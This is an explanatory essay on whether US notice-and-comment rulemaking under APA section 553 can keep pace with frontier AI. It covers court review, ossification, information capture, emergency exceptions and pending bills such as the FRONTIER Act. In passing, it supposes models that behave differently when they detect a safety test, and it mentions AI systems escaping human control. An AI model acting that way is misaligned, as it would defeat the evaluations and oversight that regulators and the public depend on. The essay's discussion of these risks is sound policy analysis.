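# Can notice-and-comment rulemaking govern fast-moving frontier AI?

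## How notice-and-comment rulemaking works and what frontier AI asks of it

US federal agencies make most of their binding regulations through notice-and-comment rulemaking. An agency publishes a draft rule, anyone may submit written comments, and the agency then issues a final rule with its reasons. People burdened by the rule can challenge it in court. Congress established the procedure in 1946 in section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). A valid rule made this way is as binding on the public as a statute. Agencies publish more than 2,000 final rules a year, on matters from pollution to banking, according to *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress.

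Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. No federal statute yet sets up a safety regime for them, but *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three bills pending in December 2026 would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Unless Congress chose otherwise, that regulator would make its rules under section 553. Whether notice and comment suits a technology whose products change every few months depends mostly on the details of the procedure.

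### One rule from start to finish

Consider a rule that does not exist yet. Under the July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for "frontier AI frameworks", the documents in which a developer lays out how it finds and contains catastrophic risks from its models. Every regulation under the bill would have to go through section 553. (Representative Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, has since revised the bill.)

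An agency can make rules only under power granted by Congress, and since 2024 the courts have enforced the limits of those grants more strictly. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* the Supreme Court ended forty years of judges deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so judges now decide the meaning themselves. Separately, the major questions doctrine requires an agency to point to clear authorization from Congress before it regulates on a matter of great economic and political significance. The Court used that doctrine to strike down the cancellation of about $430 billion in student loans, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025). An agency that stretched an older statute to cover frontier models would probably face the same objection, so a new statute is the safer starting point.

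The Under Secretary's staff would then write a draft. The APA does not specify how an agency develops a proposal or whom it consults, as the Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* (2006) points out. For the frontier AI rule, the staff would have to learn what developers test for now and which of those tests are any good. Much of that knowledge is inside the companies, so the staff and the companies would likely be talking well before the public saw any of the draft.

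The draft next goes to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which reviews "significant" rules under an executive order that President Clinton signed in 1993. OIRA staff circulate the draft to other agencies and check that it fits the President's policies. If the rule is economically significant, which roughly means effects of $100 million or more a year, the agency must also show that the benefits justify the costs. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) describes OIRA review of both the proposal and the final rule. President Trump has added a regulatory budget and a "ten-for-one" rule for new regulations. Cost-benefit analysis fits AI safety badly. An economist can estimate the cost of engineers' hours and a delayed launch, but nobody has a good estimate of how much a testing rule would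 reduce the chance of a catastrophe that has not happened.

Once OIRA clears the draft, the agency publishes it as a notice of proposed rulemaking in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily gazette. The notice must cite the legal authority for the rule and either state the rule's terms or describe the issues. Under section 553, reproduced in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, interested persons may then submit "written data, views, or arguments". The section sets no length for the comment period, but agencies typically allow at least 30 days and take most comments through Regulations.gov. The notice, the comments and the agency's supporting documents make up the docket, the public file of the rulemaking.

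Agency staff read the comments, change the text where a comment persuades them, and send the rule back through OIRA. The final rule appears in the *Federal Register* with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose and the agency's replies to comments. It generally takes effect no sooner than 30 days later, or 60 days for a major rule. Congress can still overturn it with a joint resolution under the Congressional Review Act, which provides a fast-track procedure in the Senate.

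Then someone may well sue. A plaintiff needs a concrete injury that the rule caused, which a company under a new duty can usually show. Unless the statute sets its own deadline, the plaintiff has six years to sue. In *Corner Post* (2024), the Supreme Court held that this period starts when the rule injures the plaintiff, not when the agency publishes it. A company founded after the agency wrote the rule can therefore challenge it years later. Because new AI companies keep forming, an AI rule might never be entirely safe from challenge.

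The fixed waiting periods are short: about 30 days for comment, then 30 or 60 days before the rule takes effect. Most of the delay comes from the work between those periods, and the courts strongly influence how much of that work agencies do.

### What the courts require

Under the APA, a judge sets aside a rule if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious", but not merely because a better rule was available. The Supreme Court explained in *State Farm* that a rule fails this test if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence, or reached a result too implausible to attribute to expertise. The judge considers only the reasons the agency gave when it issued the rule. Neither the agency's lawyers nor the judge can supply a better justification during the lawsuit, so the agency needs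 all of its evidence and arguments in place before it issues the final rule.

An agency that fails to answer a significant comment risks losing in court on that ground alone. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court put a Clean Air Act rule on hold because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably not replied adequately to one comment. A frontier AI developer with a large technical staff can file a long critique of a proposed test, and officials would have to address every serious point in it because the developer's lawyers will later look for any they missed.

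Courts also require the final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, close enough that nobody affected by it can fairly complain of surprise. Suppose the Under Secretary proposes tests for whether models can help people build biological weapons, and during the comment period researchers discover that the newest models behave differently when they detect a test. If commenters urge the agency to address this but the notice never raised the subject, the agency may have to publish a new proposal and take comments again. This is the most direct conflict between the procedure and the technology, because the more the field changes between the proposal and the final rule, the more new findings the agency must either leave out or start over to include.

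If an agency loses in court, the court can vacate the rule and leave the agency to start again. Agencies therefore build extensive records, answer every comment, and hesitate to change rules that have survived, a pattern critics call ossification. Some of the law counters this tendency. Courts may not add procedural steps beyond those in the APA, and they are sometimes especially deferential to an agency's scientific or technical predictions, which would make up much of AI safety regulation. An agency that changes its policy must give a reasoned explanation but, since *FCC v. Fox*, need not prove the new policy better than the old. Anyone may petition to amend a rule, and a court can compel action that an agency has unreasonably delayed. But the APA treats amending or repealing a rule as rulemaking, so each revision normally requires a new round of notice and comment.

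### Ways around the procedure

An agency that needs to act quickly has several ways around notice and comment. The best known is the good cause exception, which applies when notice and comment are "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The Justice Department's 1947 manual on the APA, quoted in Hart-Curran and Kranz's *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (2026), gives the example of an aviation board that changes an air safety rule without waiting for comments because accident investigators have found that it needs changing at once. Courts read the exception narrowly. They accept threats to public safety as good cause, but only where the agency has documented them in its record, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025). An incident with a specific model might well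 qualify, but the continuing improvement of models in general probably would not, since an agency that has watched it for years would struggle to call the next improvement an emergency.

Agencies that invoke good cause often use an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately. The public comments afterwards, and the agency promises to publish a revised version in response. One analysis cited by the Congressional Research Service found that agencies never replaced 69 percent of interim final rules issued under President Obama and 82 percent of those issued in the first Trump term. Even when agencies do replace them, the comments may have less influence, and Seidenfeld (2023) warns that the eventual rule might be worse than one that had gone through comment first. For uncontroversial matters, agencies can use a direct final rule, which takes effect on a set date unless someone objects.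 Both types are fairly rare among major rules. GAO counted 128 interim or direct final rules without a prior proposal among the 1,177 major rules published between January 2013 and January 2025, and the pandemic accounts for many of those.

Guidance is even quicker. An agency can publish an interpretive rule, which explains how it reads the law, or a policy statement, which announces how it plans to act, without a comment period, and can change either just as easily. But guidance does not bind the public, so a developer could ignore a regulator's advice on model testing even if the regulator updated it every month. Judges may also be unable to review guidance, because a suit under the APA must challenge a final action with legal consequences.

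Section 553 exempts some subjects altogether, including military and foreign affairs functions and the government's own contracts and grants. Agencies might try to use the military and foreign affairs exemption for AI rules, since national security arguments are easy to make in AI policy, but a recent case suggests caution. In February 2026 the Justice Department relied partly on the foreign affairs exception to change immigration appeals without prior comment. A federal district court rejected its reading of the exception because it would have covered practically any immigration rule, and vacated the offending parts of the change. Hart-Curran and Kranz note that the government has appealed. Congress can also waive notice and comment by statute, as it did for the pandemic loan program for small businesses.

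The remaining way for an agency to avoid notice and comment is to decide a single case. Section 553 governs rules, and an order to one company about one model is not a rule. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July bill, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes such a power. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a frontier model for up to 90 days at a time on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and the developer could seek an expedited hearing and then go to court. Orders can be fast, but each one covers only the model under review, and they work better when a rule already defines what counts as too dangerous.

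Negotiated rulemaking adds a step before notice and comment. Under a 1990 statute, an agency may convene a committee, normally of at most 25 people, to represent the interests that a rule would significantly affect. At least one member must come from the agency. The committee tries to agree on a draft, and agreement must be unanimous unless the committee chooses another standard. The agency must intend to use an agreed draft as far as the law allows, but the agreement does not bind it, and the draft still goes out for public comment. An agency may use this process only if, among other conditions, the affected interests are few enough to identify and a balanced committee has a reasonable chance of agreeing in a fixed time.

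### What a frontier AI rule would contain

The July text before the U.S. House of Representatives gives a fair idea of the parts, some of which the bill would fix itself and others of which it would leave to regulation:

- **Who is covered.** A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Duties grow with the developer's size, and the heaviest fall on companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.
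- **What developers test for.** Each large developer sets risk thresholds and checks its models against them. The risk in question is catastrophic: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident in which a model helps with a weapon, commits what would be a serious crime in a human, or escapes control.
- **What they report.** A developer publishes a safety report with each new model. It tells the government within 72 hours when it has reason to believe that a critical incident has occurred, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).
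- **When release can stop.** The July bill relies on the emergency orders described above. The MONITOR Act, one of the other pending bills, would instead require government approval before a developer released an advanced model.

Much of this could stand for a decade. Stealing a model's weights will still count as theft, and a 72-hour deadline will make as much sense for the next generation of models as for this one. The tests will need to change sooner. A test for dangerous biological knowledge stops being useful once all new models pass it or all fail it, and a safeguard that holds against today's attacks may not hold in six months. The bill's drafters plainly expected this, and would have the Under Secretary review the framework requirements at least once a year. Independent verification organizations, private bodies that the government would license to assess the largest developers, would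 have to explain how their benchmarks will keep pace, and would lose their licenses if new technology made their methods obsolete.

As training becomes more efficient, developers need fewer operations to reach a given level of capability, so over time dangerous models can fall below a fixed compute threshold. The July text requires the Under Secretary to consider these gains when reviewing the threshold every two years, but allows regulations only to raise it. Lowering it would take an act of Congress.

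### Staying current and resisting capture

A procedure for making these rules has to pass two tests. The first is whether it keeps the rules current. When models change in a way that matters for safety, the binding requirement must change before the old one becomes completely ineffective. The lag between the technology and the law measures this, and it includes the time to revise a rule as well as the time to write it.

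Rulemaking also has to resist capture. Regulation is captured when the regulated industry, by its own efforts, consistently shifts it away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. Capture is narrower than influence. If a developer shows in a comment that a proposed test flags harmless models, and the agency repeats the experiment, agrees and drops the test, the industry has influenced the rule and the rule has improved. Section 553 exists to allow that kind of influence. But if every test that might delay a release disappears over several revisions, each time on evidence that only developers could produce and nobody else could check, that starts to look like capture, although one would still have to show that the public lost by it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites Daniel Carpenter for the point that a match between a rule and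 one group's wishes does not establish capture. It also explains that AI regulation is exposed to capture because regulators depend on technical expertise that the regulated firms are often best placed to supply. Information capture is a special case in which firms gain control through the sheer volume and complexity of what they submit.

The two tests conflict because an interim final rule or private consultation saves time partly by leaving out outsiders who would have objected. A large developer will usually find another way to reach the regulator, but a university laboratory may be able to do so only through the docket.

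Skeptics argue that rulemaking cannot keep up with frontier AI, because an agency will still be answering comments about one generation of models when the next one arrives. Others think it can if Congress designs the statute for speed, with clear authority, deadlines and scheduled reviews. A third group would rely mainly on other tools, such as guidance, contracts, orders or private verifiers. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law.

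## The case that rulemaking cannot keep up with frontier AI

Skeptics of AI rulemaking draw on arguments that legal scholars made separately, some of them decades before frontier AI existed. The oldest concerns agencies' fear of losing in court. Later ones concern who supplies the facts for a technical rule, how long those facts stay true, and how little power over AI Congress has given any agency.

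### Why agencies over-prepare

Rulemaking once looked like the efficient way to regulate, because an agency could settle a technical question once for a whole industry instead of arguing about it in every case. McGarity (1992) argued in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* that by the 1990s so many procedures, analyses and outside reviews had accumulated that this advantage was no longer obvious. McGarity, a law professor at the University of Texas, repeated the argument to a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Thomas O. McGarity* (2013).

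Courts expanded the concise statement required by the APA into a reasoned explanation that answers every material comment. Congress added requirements to study a rule's effects on small businesses and its costs to states and private firms. Presidents added cost-benefit analysis, which for an important rule can take a year or more of staff time and cost over $1 million. Regulated firms then hire consultants and lawyers to attack every part of this work, and the agency feels it must answer every attack.

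A court that sends a rule back often finds only that the agency left something out of its explanation. Fixing the rule can still be hard, because staff move to other projects and officials forget why they made their choices, and sometimes the rule never reappears. Program managers therefore try to make each rule survive the harshest possible review the first time, and writing up the record may become the slowest part of the job. McGarity had even seen agencies take public comment on their own summaries of earlier comments. Managers have some reason to worry about losing in court. Phillips and Moffa (2026), discussing a rule on share buybacks that the Securities and Exchange Commission failed to defend, note that agencies across the government regularly lose such cases.

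An agency that has been through this once has little reason to reopen the rule. The law requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its national air quality standards every five years, but McGarity reported that the agency rarely finished a review unless someone sued. Some agencies nearly stop writing rules. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration set workplace standards for asbestos, vinyl chloride and benzene in its early years. By McGarity's account, its output then fell sharply, and its work on hazardous chemicals stopped from 2001 until it proposed a silica dust standard in August 2013.

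Procedure may not explain all of that. McGarity says that a White House opposed to regulation can use OIRA review to hold rules back, so policy probably explains some of the silence. He also limits his claim to "high stakes" rules, those that start a new program or set a precedent with large economic consequences, and concedes that the process works reasonably well for routine rules and many major ones. But a first rule on frontier models would almost certainly be high stakes, so his claim would still apply. A better objection is that scholars accepted the ossification thesis for years without seriously testing it. Yackee and Yackee (2012) made this complaint, then timed several decades of rules themselves.

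Kovacs (2018) blames judges for much of the burden, arguing that Congress deliberately kept the APA's rulemaking provisions minimal and that the courts later added requirements that contradict the statute's text and history. If so, Congress could remove much of the burden without giving up notice and comment. McGarity would welcome that, since he calls the procedure broken but "extremely valuable" and wants lighter review by both the courts and the White House.

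### Who fills the record

Even an agency with plenty of time depends on the facts it receives. Wagner (2010) argues in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* that firms can gain control of the technical rules that will bind them as a result. A firm wins by wearing everyone else down with more information than they can process, without having to persuade anyone on the merits. Wagner thinks this information capture works even on officials who are determined to resist, and sometimes when the firms are not trying to manipulate anything. Older theories of capture assumed that officials had become sympathetic to an industry.

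Wagner thinks this happens because administrative law does not make participants filter what they submit. Nothing limits the length or technical detail of a comment, and firms that might sue later have good reason to raise every possible issue, because they need each one on the record. Agencies have a similar incentive to include too much, since courts reject rules for explaining too little, but Wagner found no case of a court rejecting one because its explanation was too long or too hard to follow. Agencies therefore engage in what she calls "defensive overkill", and groups with small budgets stop trying to keep up. Since a final rule cannot stray far from the proposal, agencies also settle many of the hard questions before they publish the proposal, when they talk mostly to industry.

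Wagner's example is an EPA rule from the 1990s on toxic vapors from chemical storage tanks. The main requirement was simply that most tanks have lids with tight seals. It was harder to decide how to detect a failed seal. EPA could have required continuous monitors or regular checks with a handheld detector, but it settled for a yearly visual inspection by a company employee. A company that found a leak had 45 days to fix it and could grant itself two 30-day extensions, and it kept the records on its own premises.

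EPA had met industry groups at least three times before it published the proposal. Twenty-two companies and trade associations commented on the tank provisions, compared with two public interest groups and four states or associations of state regulators. The final rule, which also covered other equipment, ran to 223 pages and dealt with more than a hundred disputed issues. EPA did not explain in the rule why the inspections were so lenient, and Wagner saw no sign that anyone had objected. She suspects that the few outsiders could not follow every issue, and that EPA may have conceded this one to win industry's support on others. That is plausible, but the lack of objections could also mean that outsiders noticed the issue and did not much mind the result.

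A frontier AI rule could go the same way. Many people would notice if the regulator dropped the requirement to test models for help with biological weapons. Far fewer would notice changes to the clauses on how hard testers must try to elicit dangerous answers, or how much a developer may change a model before testing it again, though those clauses would largely determine whether the tests were meaningful. The developers would know best what each version would cost them.

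The Tobin Project, however, argues in the conclusion of its book *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that past claims of capture were often greatly exaggerated, and it counts the public comment period among the defenses against capture. Wagner's own proposals keep the comment period. She would have judges defer more to an agency when a balanced range of groups had taken part, and would let officials draft ideas early on without pressure from interest groups or lawsuits.

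### Rules for last year's models

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) applies McGarity's argument to fast-changing technology. Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, calls ossification troubling in stable fields and "catastrophic" in fields such as AI, because technology can change the problem while an agency is still writing the rule. The finished rule then "assumes a world that no longer exists". A rule against one form of online deception might be useless by the time it takes effect, or might block a harmless product that nobody had thought of when the agency drafted the rule.

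According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation takes years. Developers also keep changing models after release, which makes it hard to define what a rule covers. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) describes a similar problem at government agencies that use AI for decisions such as disability benefits. Administrative law expects agencies to take separate actions, each with a fixed basis, so it is unclear which updates to an AI system should trigger a new procedure. One proposal is to set a threshold in advance, such as a given shift in approval rates. A safety rule for frontier models would need a similar line between a minor update and a new model, and a developer might have good reason to keep its updates just below that line.

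Dickinson's deeper argument comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. A lawmaker who wants to maximize welfare needs both scientific facts and knowledge of people's circumstances and preferences. Nobody can gather the latter in one place, because much of it exists only when people make their choices. Dickinson points out that after a century of interest we still do not know whether moderate drinking is good for us, and asks how anyone could write wise laws on generative AI today. This argument is stronger against detailed rules on, say, the design of user interfaces than against the core of a frontier safety rule, because a regulator can require a company to report the theft of a model's weights without knowing users' preferences.

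Dickinson would rely on general law, such as negligence, fraud and product liability, rather than new statutes and rules. Judges adapt this law to new technology case by case. He contrasts rules, which settle the details in advance, with standards such as reasonableness, which leave them for later. Standards age better because a judge can decide what is reasonable at the time of the case.

Dickinson's own case study suggests that courts can also be slow. In the 1980s Congress passed an anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, that punished anyone who "exceeds authorized access" to a computer. As computers spread, that phrase came close to making it a crime to check personal email at work. Lower courts disagreed about its meaning for decades, until the Supreme Court settled the matter in 2021. Dickinson blames Congress for writing a technology-specific law, but the phrase was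 broad, much like the standards he recommends, and courts could have clarified it sooner.

He also wants the law to wait for harm before it restricts anything. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, worry instead that if AI systems escape human control, a reaction may come too late. They accept that governments usually act after a disaster, as Congress did when it created the Federal Aviation Administration after a midair collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956. A regulator who shares their worry needs rules made in advance, so the speed of rulemaking becomes a serious problem.

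### Old statutes and new powers

Alex Mark, of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, and Aaron Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, study which legal challenges could block two policies for dangerous AI. One is approval regulation, which would require a developer to show that a model is safe before training or releasing it, roughly as drug companies do with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The other is a system for keeping sensitive AI research secret, modeled on the law for nuclear weapons research. They expect the secrecy system to face the most trouble from the First Amendment, and they conclude that the largest obstacle to approval regulation will be the administrative constraints on rulemaking.

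Mark and Scher begin with legal authority. EPA had relied on the words "best system of emission reduction" in the Clean Air Act to push power companies from coal towards gas, wind and solar. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court applied the major questions doctrine and held that Congress had not clearly authorized such a large change to the energy market. Mark and Scher have no doubt that approval regulation would count as a major question, given that private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024.

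No existing statute looks strong enough to support binding rules for frontier AI. The FDA can regulate AI in medical devices and the Federal Aviation Administration can regulate it in aircraft, but neither has power over the training or release of a general-purpose model. The National Institute of Standards and Technology can write only voluntary standards. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Nobody challenged the order in court before President Trump revoked it, but Mark and Scher consider the act a poor basis for safety rules, since Congress wrote it to secure supplies for national defense, not to hold products back. An agency that used the act to block a model's release would have to defend its interpretation in court, and since *Loper Bright* judges owe that interpretation no deference.

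Even if a new statute gave an agency the authority it needs, the ordinary rulemaking timetable would still apply. OIRA may take up to 90 days to review the proposal and another 90 to review the final rule. The comment period usually lasts 30 to 60 days, or as long as 180 for a complex rule. Even with a short comment period, these steps can take about seven months, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer comments. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the agency also needs approval from the White House budget office to put the same questions to ten or more persons. Mark and Scher estimate that this approval could take up to 208 days (the steps they list add up to 268), and they expect the agency to need fresh approval whenever a change in its safety requirements changes what it asks. They want Congress to exempt AI regulation from much of this process.

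Mark and Scher overstate the difficulty in places. An agency must answer only significant comments, although they write that it must answer all of them. More importantly, they treat each model as needing its own rule when they warn that OIRA review would take too long for an agency to regulate the newest one. The FDA writes general rules on what evidence it needs and then decides on each drug by order. An AI regulator could do the same, and would need notice and comment only when the general criteria changed. That could still happen often if model designs and safety methods advance, as Mark and Scher expect, faster than an agency can collect the evidence to defend its criteria in court.

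The legal argument is also in tension with Dickinson's. Congress can most easily give clear authority by being specific, but specific provisions about a technology are the ones that go out of date. The July text of the FRONTIER Act runs this risk because it sets a compute threshold that the regulator could raise but not lower. Mark and Scher think a statute can avoid this problem without naming every measure, as long as it plainly puts measures of that kind within the agency's power. Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can also give an agency discretion over details, within constitutional limits.

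### What speed would not fix

Several steps in the skeptics' case are factual claims, such as the claim that important rules take years. Jordan (2000) concluded that court review might hold agencies back less severely than critics such as McGarity claim, and that it can improve agencies' reasoning. The claim that agencies leave old rules alone also looks doubtful. In *Dynamic Rulemaking*, Wagner, West and colleagues, including McGarity, studied 462 revisions to 183 rules at three agencies and found that agencies have their own reasons to update rules. Information capture is harder to check, because much of the influence occurs before the docket opens and leaves little trace.

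If Congress passed a clear statute and the regulator could revise its rules in six months, McGarity's complaint would largely disappear. Dickinson's point about outdated rules would be much weaker, at least for requirements that stay sensible for a year or so, but his argument from Hayek would stand because it concerns the limits of what regulators can know. The need for clear authority would also remain, because a court can strike down a quick rule as easily as a slow one if the agency had no power to make it.

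Information capture might get worse under tight deadlines. EPA wrote the storage tank rule under a statutory deadline and finished it in three and a half years. Wagner explains that an agency in this position can expect environmental groups to sue if it is late and industry to sue if it leaves a complaint unanswered, so the easiest course is to give in to many of industry's complaints and publish the rule. An AI regulator with six months to revise a testing rule would have very little time to repeat a developer's experiments before deciding whether to trust the results.

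## The case that rulemaking can work if Congress designs it for speed

Even if everything McGarity says about delay is right, there can still be a case for putting frontier AI rules through notice and comment. Statutes, presidential orders and court decisions caused the delay, and Congress can override nearly all of them in a law that covers only frontier AI. Whether that is worth doing depends on what the public would lose if an agency skipped notice and comment.

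### What the procedure protects

A rule binds companies whether or not they have made voluntary commitments, and they can't withdraw from it if they change their minds. Twenty advocacy organizations, from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, made this point central to a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders. They acknowledged progress on voluntary agreements that give outsiders some view of frontier development, but complained that such agreements reach only as far as the companies allow. They asked Congress to let the government set mandatory, enforceable safety standards, to require independent audits, and to leave states free to go further. The letter did not specify a procedure. But Congress is unlikely to write technical standards into a statute, so an agency would have to write them, and section 553 is the default procedure.

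Three days earlier, Schiff (2026), a Democratic senator from California, had made a similar argument in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. He wrote that Congress had let technology companies regulate themselves for a decade and had failed on social media as a result. He welcomed the biggest AI companies' calls for regulation and liked the idea of placing independent monitors inside them, but he thought it would take legislation to make every company accept one.

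Companies benefit from rules too. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to stop Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, from letting foreign nationals use its new model Fable 5. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public altogether. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, takes no position on whether the order was wise, but objects that the government seemed to be caught by surprise, relied on powers not designed for frontier AI, and gave the company no due process. A published rule might not have anticipated the particular vulnerability that worried officials, but Anthropic would at least have known in advance what kind of danger leads to a withdrawal, and a court could have checked the order against the rule.

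Section 553 also gives everyone the same right to comment. A university laboratory that finds a flaw in a proposed test can put its finding in the docket, and if the flaw is significant the agency must answer, even if it would not otherwise have consulted the laboratory. The storage tank rule Wagner studied shows how unevenly people use this right. But because EPA had to keep a public record, Wagner could count the companies and public interest groups that took part and look for objections to the yearly inspections. Private meetings between a regulator and a few developers would leave much less evidence of who was involved and what they said.

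An agency must give reasons when it weakens a rule as well as when it writes one. In 1981 the federal traffic safety agency dropped a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts. Insurers sued, and in *State Farm* the Supreme Court held that the agency had not justified the change. If an AI regulator, after lobbying from developers, dropped a test of whether models help with biological weapons, it would have to justify that decision too. Challenging a weakened rule can be harder than challenging a new one, however, because a plaintiff must show an injury. A developer can easily show that a new test injures it, while a laboratory or a safety charity may have trouble showing that the lack of one does. Congress cannot waive the injury requirement because it comes from the Constitution.

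### Section 3 of the FRONTIER Act, clause by clause

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) with four colleagues on July 23, 2026, seven weeks after a discussion draft. That is fast for Congress on any subject, as *Congress moves at tech pace* points out. The bill then went to committee, and by December Trahan had a revised version without Obernolte's name on it. Even unusually quick legislators would therefore struggle to update testing requirements every year by statute. Obernolte said in a statement from his office that Congress had to make sure the regulatory framework "keeps pace", and the July text tries to do this by giving most of the updating to the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

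Section 3 of the text before the U.S. House of Representatives opens by requiring every regulation under the act to follow section 553. The regulator would still have some room in an emergency, because section 553 includes a good cause exception.

The next clause gives the Under Secretary 180 days from enactment to issue minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks. The requirements would have to cover nine topics listed elsewhere in the bill, including how a developer sets risk thresholds, decides whether to release a model or use it internally, secures model weights, and uses outside assessors. At each yearly review, the Under Secretary would have to change the rules only after judging a change "necessary or appropriate". A second set of rules, on licensing private verifiers, would be due on the same day.

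A third 180-day rulemaking would settle when a change to a model counts as a "substantial modification," which would trigger a new public report on the model's risks. A developer might try to keep its updates just below that threshold. The bill's examples are letting customers fine-tune a model in a new way, releasing its weights, and adding a feature, all of which concern how the developer deploys the model. But a developer could also make a model far more capable through further training without deploying it any differently. The Under Secretary would have to decide whether the definition covers that case, and a developer who disliked the answer would probably sue, so Congress would do well to settle the question in the bill.

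The deadlines look too tight for the ordinary process. Mark and Scher's seven-month timeline is already longer than the 180-day deadline, and it leaves out drafting. The office that would have to write three rules at once does not exist yet. Section 3 contains no exemption from White House review or the Paperwork Reduction Act, although those are the steps Congress could most easily shorten. OIRA can finish its White House review in less than the 90 days it is allowed. Still, a regulator with six months to complete a seven-month process would be strongly tempted to skip public comment.

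But the bill has a useful fallback if the Under Secretary doesn't finish the rules on time. Large developers would still have to publish and follow their frameworks, and hire an outside auditor, within a year of enactment or 90 days of becoming large enough, whichever came later. The public would then have frameworks that covered the nine topics but met no minimum standard of detail, which is worse than the full design but much better than nothing. The bill has no such fallback for verifiers, because nobody could become one until the licensing rules existed.

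Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the rulemaking power in the July bill as "narrow", which is probably an advantage because courts will read the law closely. An Under Secretary who issued minimum requirements for risk thresholds could cite the sentence that ordered them, something EPA could not do when it tried to move power companies away from coal. Bullock had criticized an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, for letting auditors assess a developer's safeguards without making clear what would happen if the safeguards were inadequate. He doubted that courts would let the agency fill this gap with its general rulemaking power. The July text at least tells the Under Secretary to make provisions on "circumstances mandating corrective action", although it does not settle whether the developer or the verifier would have to take that action.

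### What could start at once and what would wait

By early December 2026, the July text was competing with two stronger proposals. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November, followed by a discussion draft. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to his news release. Hashim and colleagues find the revised FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three because it contains no binding federal safety standards. A law without such standards would need fewer rules, and each would be easier to write, since telling a company what to disclose is simpler than defining how safe its model must be. The drawback is that a company could disclose everything and still release a dangerous model, unless the government used its power to block it.

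The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, so a slow agency would hold up companies' products, whereas delay in an ordinary rulemaking leaves companies operating under the old requirements. Companies that need approval have a reason to help the agency finish its criteria. They also have a reason to press for easy criteria, and an agency with a long queue of models may give in.

The SAFE AI Act would place the heaviest demands on rulemaking. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before any deployment, including internal use. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, could also require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues note that this would in effect allow the center to ban fully automated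 AI research. The power would also help with lag, because a regulator that cannot revise a rule faster could slow the growth that makes the rule go out of date. No earlier statute mentioned by the skeptics gave an agency quite this power, and companies would fight any attempt to use it.

Most of the SAFE measures would wait 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem given the pace of AI. The delay is partly defensible, because a new office would need much closer to 18 months than to 180 days to write difficult standards and take comments on them.

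The draft covers the gap with emergency powers that would let the Commerce Secretary order a halt almost immediately after enactment. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), describes this authority as "targeted" and limited to models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

The July FRONTIER Act shows how such an order could be fast without being arbitrary. The Secretary could restrict a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, but would need a full written finding to issue a 90-day order. Each order would have to state its reasons and what the developer must do to have it lifted, and the Secretary would have to justify it at a hearing. Violations could cost a company $10 million a day. The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict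 a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so officials acting for that reason could no longer use export controls as they did in June.

State law is another safeguard against a late federal rule. The July bill would have stopped states from adding their own requirements for reporting, auditing and transparency about catastrophic risk, which would have made federal delay more harmful. None of the three later bills overrides stronger state laws, and Jacobs calls the SAFE proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". Companies might face several sets of requirements, but California or New York could act while the Commerce Department was still reviewing comments.

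### Fixing the goal and leaving the method open

Congress can also reduce how often a rule needs revising. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, distinguish specific rules, such as testing for dangerous capabilities by a named protocol, from principles, such as keeping frontier systems safe and secure. Like Dickinson, they expect specific rules to go out of date sooner, and they add that such rules encourage box-ticking. But specific rules give developers more certainty and cost less to enforce. Principles suit a regulator who does not yet know exactly what developers should do. Most requirements can fall somewhere between the two, and the right balance may change over time.

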